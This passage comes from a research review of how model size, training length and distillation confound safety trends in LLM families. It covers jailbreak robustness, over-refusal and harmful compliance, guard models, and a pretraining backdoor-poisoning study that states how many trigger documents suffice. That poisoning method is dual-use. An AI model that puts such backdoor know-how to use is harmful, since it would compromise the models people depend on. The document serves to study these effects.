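Differences in numerical precision and grading accuracy could distort trends like these. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model at reduced precision, about one label in ten changed. They used full precision for every model, but researchers often store large models at lower precision to fit them into memory, as Dombrowski and colleagues had to with Llama 3.1 405B, and precision then varies with size. Aamir and Bin Adil checked their grading model against a human reader only on answers from a 1.5B and a 1B model, where the two agreed 81 per cent of the time, so its accuracy on the larger models is unknown.

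### Families that supposedly differ only in size

To separate the effect of size from that of alignment, Deniz and colleagues compare models within the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3/3.5 families. They explicitly state the assumption behind this kind of comparison, that models within a family share an architecture and post-training and differ only in size. Their benchmark, aiXamine, averages nine scores for safety, security and privacy, each from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The table shows the overall average and three of the nine scores.

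| Model | Overall | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness | Avoiding false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.9 | 97.0 | 67.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.8 | 94.3 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 96.6 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 94.1 | 47.8 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 93.8 | 53.5 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 93.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4 | 92.8 | 49.7 | 57.1 |
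| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 92.7 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 59.0 | 94.8 | 54.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 63.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.4 | 85.2 | 98.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74.9 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 99.5 | 71.5 |

Meta and Alibaba both report using larger models to improve smaller ones in post-training. This contradicts the assumption that Deniz and colleagues cite those reports to support. The four Llama models also come from three releases, and only the two smallest were pruned.

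Deniz and colleagues conclude that scores rise quickly up to about 4B parameters and then level off, and infer that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. In Llama, the overall score rises by 7.9 points from the 1B to the 3B, but by only 2.2 from the 3B to the 70B, which is about 22 times as large. The scores again level off after the largest pruned model, here the 3B. It scores within a point of the 8B, which is its probable parent and one of its teachers. Successful distillation would produce this result even if there were no minimum size.

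Gemma 3's score keeps rising past 4B. It rises by about 2.9 points per unit of ln N between the 1B and 4B, 3.8 between the 4B and 12B, and 1.4 between the 12B and 27B. The rise slows between the 12B and 27B, where distillation probably stops and tokens per parameter fall by almost half. Distillation may have lifted the 12B's score close to the 27B's, but the scores may also be approaching the best this kind of model can do.

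Qwen3.5 has the clearest jump, between the 2B and 4B models, where jailbreak robustness rises from 62.8 to 98.6 and safety alignment falls from 96.3 to 85.2. Both scores change far less below 2B and above 4B. These abrupt changes in opposite directions look more like a difference in post-training, or in how the models ran during the test, than a gradual effect of size. Jailbreak robustness and avoiding false claims together account for about three quarters of the jump in the overall score, so the apparent threshold for general safety depends largely on two of the nine tests.

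Llama's jailbreak robustness falls at every step from the 1B to the 70B, but this apparent inverse scaling may not mean that larger models are less robust in general. Part of the benchmark hides harmful requests in codes such as Base64, and the 1B may seem robust because it can't decode them and so can't comply. The 70B is a Llama 3.3 model, the release that was unusually compliant in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, so its low robustness may reflect that release rather than its size.

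In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) chose their models to avoid such mixing. They rejected Llama 3.x because combining its releases would introduce differences in training data and procedure. Instead, they used Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, which Meta trained separately from scratch on the same amount of text. They fine-tuned all three to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing.

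Accuracy rose with size on both tasks, from 85.5 to 91.1 per cent on the first and from 89.0 to 92.3 per cent on the second. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, had no consistent relationship with size. The models tended to rely on different words in the input, even when they gave the same answer.

None of the Llama 2 models inherited weights from another, so lineage can't explain these results. But Rai and colleagues did not control for training length, and the 7B model had about ten times as many training tokens per parameter as the 70B. An irregular trend in calibration could mean that size has no consistent effect, or that the effects of size and training length partly cancel.

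### Why refusal can look flat

Gemma 3's safety-alignment score barely changes with size, from 93.8 for the 1B model to 92.7 for the 27B, while its score for avoiding false claims rises from 33.2 to 58.3. This pattern would be expected if the students learned their teacher's refusal behavior but not all of its knowledge. A shared teacher could explain the flat trend in refusal, but other explanations are possible.

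Google may have given every size the same safety training. The *Gemma 2* report describes one post-training recipe for the family, which Google chose to improve helpfulness while limiting harm and false statements. A model of any size can learn from the same examples to refuse openly harmful requests. This explanation overlaps with the shared-teacher one, because a larger model wrote most of the sample answers, but it doesn't depend on distillation in pretraining.

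The test may also be too easy to separate the sizes. When the smallest model already scores above 90, larger ones have little room to improve. Llama's scores, between 94.1 and 97.0, are almost as flat, though Meta did not distil the 8B or the 70B in pretraining. Refusal scores can therefore be flat across sizes without the kind of teacher that Gemma's small models had. The Llama models did share some post-training, so this comparison can't rule out shared safety tuning as the cause.

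Some measures still vary with model size when models share the same kind of post-training. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models, the three Gemma 2 models, which all had the same kind of post-training, scored 1126 at 2B, 1187 at 9B and 1218 at 27B. At these ratings, the 27B would win about 63 per cent of comparisons against the 2B and about 54 per cent against the 9B.

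Comparing two generations at one size suggests how much post-training might matter. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are almost the same size, and probably neither was distilled from a teacher in pretraining. On aiXamine, jailbreak robustness fell from 67.0 in Gemma 2 to 48.0 in Gemma 3, while the score for answering harmless requests without needless refusals rose from 73.8 to 94.6. Both differences are larger than those between Gemma 3 1B and 27B on the same measures. The generations also differ in data and architecture, but barely in size, so a researcher who mixed them to get more sizes could easily mistake a difference between generations for a size trend.

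### Refusal within and between families

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and concluded that refusal behaviour varies less across generations and sizes within a model family than it does between families. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that lead to unsafe answers. The two were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily safer.

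Their statistical test compares the differences between Llama and Qwen with the differences inside each. It gave p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance, neither significant at the usual level. Six models reproduce the published over-refusal result exactly: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 7B versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. The test therefore appears to compare generations at about one size, which can't support a claim about scale. Llama wasn't very stable even at that size, with over-refusal rates of 6.6, 17.1 and 8.6 per cent on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups.

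The audit includes some models of other sizes. The table gives their results on OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless requests that sound risky.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
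| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |

In the Llama results, larger models refuse less and comply with more harmful requests, but size may not be the cause. Over-refusal also fell by two thirds between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the same size. The 70B comes from a still later release, so its low over-refusal rate may continue a change in Meta's post-training. The three Qwen2.5 models, all from one release, have nearly the same rates on both measures. The smallest may have had ten times as many training tokens per parameter as the largest. That difference had little visible effect on this test, but the rates are so close to zero that there was little room for one.

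DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B shows how much distillation can change refusal at a fixed model size. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B on answers from its reasoning model, R1. The two 32B models share their pretraining and refuse harmless requests at similarly low rates, but the distilled model complied with 15.7 per cent of harmful requests, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B assistant complied with none. No gap between Qwen2.5 sizes in the audit is nearly this large.

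The choice of judge affects measured rates of harmful compliance far more than those of over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models grade every answer, and the correlation between the two judges' results was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11 per cent with one judge and 1.12 per cent with the other. A size trend of one or two percentage points in harmful compliance could therefore depend on the judge. The main judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which also graded its own answers.

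### Small guard models that beat larger ones

Guard models are classifiers that flag harmful requests to a chatbot. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, 935 of which they should have flagged. Two model families included two sizes from the same generation, and in both the smaller model was more accurate. Young describes this as inverse scaling.

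| Guard model | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |

Young suggests that larger models may overfit to their training data. For Llama Guard, the separate results for harmful and harmless prompts suggest a simpler explanation. The 1B flags many more prompts of both kinds than the 8B, including 36 per cent of harmless prompts against about 3 per cent. This raised its overall accuracy because almost two thirds of the test prompts were harmful. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the 1B would score 60.9 per cent and the 8B 59.6, and the 8B would be ahead once harmless prompts made up more than about 52 per cent. Most requests to a chatbot are presumably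 harmless, so the 8B could easily be more accurate in use.

The two Llama Guard models also inherit differences from their base models. Meta built the 1B guard on the pruned Llama 3.2 1B and the 8B guard on Llama 3.1 8B. If one guard flags prompts more readily than the other, the cause could be pretraining, guard training or size.

ShieldGemma is the more convincing case. Its 2B model flagged 13 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the 9B and passed almost as many of the harmless ones, so its advantage would remain in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Google built both on distilled Gemma 2 models, so this pair is better matched than most, though the two base models were trained on different amounts of text.

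The result is sensitive to the instructions that accompany each prompt. When Young tried seven instruction templates, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent, a spread more than twice the 7.7-point gap between the 2B and 9B models. He didn't test the 9B model this way, so its score might rise with a different template.

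## Ways to tell size apart from training length and distillation

Developers built most of the models in the trends above for use, not for comparison. A researcher can avoid some of the hidden differences by training models to compare them, or by using a family that someone else trained for research. Four designs are available, and each measures something different. In the table, b is again the effect of size at equal tokens per parameter, and c is the effect of tokens per parameter at equal size.

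| Design | Held fixed | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | Pretraining text | Size, and with it tokens per parameter | b − c |
| Equal ratio | Tokens per parameter | Size and total tokens | b |
| One size, several lengths | Size | Total tokens | c |
| Twin models | Size and tokens | Whether the model had a teacher | The effect of distillation |

### The same text for every size

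Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. They used the same batch size and architectural choices for every model, including some that they expected to hurt the smaller ones. Tokens per parameter fall from about 4,300 for the smallest model to 25 for the largest, so the slope is b − c, as in Llama 3.1. Unlike Llama 3.1, Pythia has exact token counts and did not use larger models to train smaller ones.

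About 45 per cent of the way through training, the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to score higher on questions whose terms appeared more often in the training text, while the smaller models mostly did not. All the models had read the same text, so the data can't explain the difference. The smaller models also had more tokens per parameter, so too little training for their size can't explain it either.

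The team published 154 checkpoints of each model, so the models can also be roughly compared at equal numbers of training tokens per parameter. The 12B finished at 25 tokens per parameter, and the 1.4B reached about the same ratio at step 17,000 of 143,000. But an early checkpoint may be worse than a model whose whole training run used that many tokens, as the *EvoLM* experiments found.

By the 6ND rule, training one copy of the Pythia series took about 4.5 × 10^22 operations, a sixteenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, because each model trained on only about a fiftieth as much text. The Pythia models also had no safety training, so studying refusal requires post-training all the sizes in the same way.

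The way size is measured also affects the comparison. Embeddings make up almost three quarters of the 70M model, and Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out when measuring size. Without them, the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest, compared with 171 times using the nominal sizes. The same change in behaviour is then spread over a wider range, so the slope between the smallest and largest models falls by about a fifth on a logarithmic size scale.

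### The same ratio for every size

Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras trained the Celerity family in five sizes, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, each at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. Comparing sizes at one ratio measures b, and comparing ratios at one size measures c. The 15 models therefore make it possible to separate b from c, which no family trained on a single shared corpus allows.

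The team chose 234 tokens per parameter as a compromise. They estimated that a model trained at that ratio can match the loss of a compute-optimal one with 62 per cent fewer parameters and 67 per cent more compute. At a fixed ratio, compute grows with the square of size, so small models need far less of it than large ones. The five models at 234 took about 3.8 × 10^22 operations in total, three quarters of it for the 3.9B. That is less than Google used to train Gemma 2 2B, not counting its teacher. A 70B model at the same ratio would need 16.4 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

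Equal ratios alone don't make training comparable, so the team also scaled the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) to make every model's optimiser average its updates over the same fraction of the run. The models' loss curves, each divided by its final value, then nearly coincided. When the 1.8B model's curve drifted away from the 500M's about 60 per cent of the way through, the team traced the drift to a numerical fault that began when the job restarted, and reran that part of the training. Without this check, such a fault in one model could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

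Celerity also gives a baseline for Google's distilled models. The table compares the average accuracy of models of similar size on seven benchmarks of common sense, science and reading.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Average accuracy | Compute, without any teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celerity 900M | 0.91B | 234 | 54.2% | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0B | 2,000 | 60.0% | 3.5 × 10^22 |
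| Celerity 3.9B | 3.88B | 234 | 65.3% | 2.9 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.3B | 930 | 71.1% | 1.7 × 10^23 |

The Gemma models are nearly six points ahead at both sizes, and accuracy rises by about 7.6 points per unit of ln N in both families. Google's recipe seems to have raised accuracy without changing how fast it grows with size, at least between these two sizes. Distillation could still affect that growth, because the Gemma 1B also had twice the 4B's tokens per parameter, and the two effects could cancel. Bergsma and colleagues fitted power laws to more sizes and found the steepest growth with size in the distilled Gemma models, a result they call preliminary.

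The ranking depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Gemma ranks above Celerity at equal parameter counts, and the two are about level at equal numbers of training tokens. At equal compute, they are also similar if only the student's training is counted, but Celerity ranks higher if the teacher's compute is included.

Even with controlled training, not every trend is smooth. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the five Celerity models at 234 scored 52.8, 61.2, 47.9, 65.2 and 66.6 per cent in order of size. The 900M model scored lowest, though its average over all seven tests fits the trend. A safety evaluation often consists of one test, so a similar dip there might mean very little. The team reports no safety results for Celerity, which, like Pythia, would need uniform post-training before anyone could use it to study refusal.

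### More text at the same size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) combined two of these designs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that in this case makes a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text and the trigger phrase, followed by several hundred random tokens. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models.

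The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the 600M model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the 13B model's.

The four main sizes have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so comparing them estimates b, which is close to zero for this behaviour. Size and tokens could still have opposite effects that cancel, since larger models might learn more from each poisoned document while the extra clean text dilutes the poison. The additional runs at 600M and 2B test this, because clean text varies fourfold while size stays fixed. The attack succeeded about equally well throughout, so c is also close to zero at those sizes. The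 600M model's longest run used about 24 billion tokens and the 2B model's shortest used about 20 billion, and the attack had similar success in both despite the threefold difference in size.

The evidence is strong that the number of documents matters far more than their share of the corpus, but it is coarse. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the results would look the same if a 600M model needed 110 and a 13B model 240, or the reverse. The extra runs, with half and double the training tokens, also stop at 2B. By the 6ND rule, the 13B runs used over 70 per cent of the experiment's compute, and adding half and double runs at that size would have nearly tripled the total.

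The team also tested a larger model, Pythia 6.9B. They took checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on a few batches of text that switches from English to German after a trigger. They used the same low learning rate for all three, which removes a common confounder in checkpoint studies. All three checkpoints had learned the backdoor well after four batches, although the last had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

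Souly and colleagues consider their results compatible with those of Bowen and colleagues, who found that larger models usually learn more from poisoned fine-tuning data. They argue that if the extra clean text used to train larger models weakens an attack even slightly, those models must learn more from each poisoned document to end up equally compromised. Their runs at fixed size suggest that this weakening is small, so the implied effect of size is small too. Souly and colleagues also measured whether a trigger produced gibberish, which is easy to detect before any safety training, while Bowen and colleagues measured whether assistants lost good behaviour they already had. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training.

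### Twin models

To isolate the effect of distillation, a developer can pretrain the same small model twice on the same text, once with a teacher and once without. Google did this with a 2B model and a 7B teacher, but the published results are benchmark scores. It isn't clear that anyone has measured refusal, honesty or jailbreak resistance on such a pair.

Work on post-training comes closer to isolating the effect of distillation. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5 32B complied with far more harmful requests than Alibaba's own assistant, but it had also gone through extra fine-tuning, which can weaken refusal regardless of who wrote the training answers. The subliminal-learning experiments have a better control, students of a teacher without the trait, but they test which traits a teacher passes on rather than the effect of having a teacher at all.

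A full test would need both comparisons. A distilled 2B model has more knowledge than its twin, so it might refuse differently because it interprets requests more accurately, even if it copied nothing from its teacher. Distilling a third model from a teacher with the same loss as the first teacher but different safety behaviour could help separate these explanations, because any difference in safety behaviour between the two distilled models would probably be inherited.

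One pair also can't correct a size trend, because students of different sizes may inherit different amounts from the teacher. For Gemma 2, Google would need to train twins of both the 2B and the 9B without a teacher. By Bergsma and colleagues' compute figures, this would take about 6.2 × 10^23 operations, a quarter of what the 27B took. Google could afford that, but most safety researchers could not.

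### Repairs for families that already exist

Researchers who can't train their own models can still check how much a trend depends on which models they include by refitting it without some of them. In a line fitted to Deniz and colleagues' four Llama models (1B, 3B, 8B and 70B), the overall safety score rises 4.9 points per tenfold increase in size. Without the pruned 1B and 3B, it rises only 1.3 points. Jailbreak robustness falls 10.5 points per tenfold increase with all four models and 8.1 points without the pruned ones. Most of the rise in the overall score therefore depends on the pruned models, while the fall in jailbreak robustness depends little on them.

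Dropping the derived members also removes the two smallest sizes, where scores may rise faster, so it is better to show the trend with and without them and mark them on the chart. Adding separately trained models of the same size helps to tell the effect of size from that of distillation. OLMo 2, for example, has 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B members with published token counts. On the seven benchmarks, the nominally 1B OLMo 2 averages 62.3 per cent and Llama 3.2 1B 58.5. Pruning and distillation evidently did not lift the small Llama model above one trained in the ordinary way, though the two also differ in data, exact size and token count.

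Plotting behaviour against compute or loss as well as size can expose other problems. The compute behind Gemma 2, including training the teacher and generating its predictions for the student, is 3.31 × 10^24 operations for the 2B model, 3.84 × 10^24 for the 9B and 2.44 × 10^24 for the 27B, so the largest model has the least compute behind it. A researcher who plots against compute should therefore say whether the total includes the teacher.

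Measuring loss only requires running each base model on the same unseen text. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, but comparing loss between families requires converting it to a common unit, such as loss per character. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, a Qwen2.5 3B model stored at about three bits per parameter had nearly the same perplexity as the 0.5B at full precision (15.4 against 15.3), but it correctly defined 47 per cent of a set of rare words, while the 0.5B defined 68 per cent. Compression caused that damage, so models that differ only in size or training length may match more closely.

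Fitting each family separately, and then repeating the pooled fit with one family left out at a time, shows whether a pooled trend depends on a single family. Either step can mislead on its own. In Bergsma and colleagues' accuracy averages, the separate slopes per unit of ln N are 4.2 points for Gemma 2, 7.6 for Llama 3.x (1B, 3B and 8B) and 5.6 for Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 32B). The pooled slope, with a separate intercept for each family, is 5.6, and it stays between 5.3 and 5.8 whichever family is left out. It looks stable even though the family slopes differ by almost a factor of two, because Qwen2.5 has the most sizes and the widest range and so dominates the fit. The separate slopes differ partly because the families cover different ranges of size, and accuracy rises faster among small models.

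A study should also state what its comparison leaves uncontrolled. *Saying, Not Knowing* covers six model families and acknowledges that none of the four studies it compares, itself included, varied only size. The reason it gives, that the data and compute for each size can't be observed, is too pessimistic for Gemma 2, because Google publishes the token counts. The Gemma 2 2B and 9B are also the best matched pair of the six, since both had a teacher and about the same number of tokens per parameter. At the lowest precision, the 2B lost 9.4 per cent of its correct definitions and the 9B lost 1.8 per cent. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the much larger gap between Llama 3.2 1B (61.1 per cent) and 3B (14.1 per cent), because Meta pruned those two models by different amounts.

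A researcher should also take the model files for every size from the same source, because another provider's low-precision copy of Llama 3.2 1B lost 43.6 per cent of its definitions.

### Gemma 2, Llama 3.x and Qwen2.5, member by member

Suppose a researcher measures harmful compliance in the assistant versions of all three families. The table gives the slope the researcher would find from each comparison under the linear model, along with the other known differences. For Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, the calculation assumes that every size was trained on the full amount of text.

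| Comparison | Increase in size | Slope in the linear model | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 3.5 times | b + 0.10c | Both distilled, the 2B from an unnamed teacher |
| Gemma 2 9B to 27B | 2.9 times | b − 0.55c | Only the 9B had a teacher in pretraining |
| Llama 3.2 1B to 3B | 2.6 times | b − c | Pruned by different amounts, then distilled |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 times | b − 0.44c | The 8B taught the 3B and was probably its parent |
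| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 8.8 times | b − c | Both had help from the 405B in post-training |
| Llama 3.1 70B to 405B | 5.8 times | b − 0.98c | The 405B had no larger model to help it |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 72B | 145 times | b − c | All read text written by 72B models |

The Gemma 2 2B and 9B come closest to measuring b, because they were trained on almost the same number of tokens per parameter. But if both learned from the same teacher, distillation may have flattened the slope between them. The 27B can't be added to this comparison, because it had no teacher and was trained on fewer tokens per parameter, so any difference between it and the 9B might not come from size. It is best used to check how closely the two smaller models resemble it, since it was probably their teacher.

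Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B supports a conclusion about size at equal tokens. That is enough for someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show what a larger model trained on proportionally more text would do. The 405B adds a third size trained on almost the same text, but its post-training was different, so a bend in the trend at 70B could come from either size or post-training. The 1B and 3B are pruned models and should be left out of the trend. Comparing them with each other shows how two pruned models differ, and comparing them with the 8B shows how much of its behaviour they may have kept. Llama 3.3 70B shouldn't replace the 3.1 version, because a change in Meta's post-training would then look like an effect of size.

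Qwen2.5 gives the best evidence on the shape of a trend with size when training tokens are equal, because it has seven sizes from one release, none of them pruned. Its three smallest models may have been trained on more than about 2,500 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune, and the 7B is close to that ratio. The researcher should therefore fit the 0.5B to 3B and the 14B to 72B separately. A different slope among the small models could mean that heavy overtraining affects the behaviour or only that the trend is curved, and data from Qwen2.5 alone can't distinguish the two.

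Combining the families gives a rough estimate of c, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose compliance falls by 4.6 points per unit of ln N between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as in the invented example, and stays flat between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. If distillation played no part and the coefficients were the same in both families, c would be about 4.2 and b about −0.4. Nearly all of Llama's apparent improvement with size would then come from the 8B having been trained on more tokens per parameter. But the Gemma pair would also be flat if both students had copied their teacher's refusals, whatever the value of b. Testing OLMo 2 7B and 13B, which had no teacher in pretraining, could make one explanation more plausible, although their post-training differs from Google's. Settling the question would require retraining the two small Gemma models without a teacher.
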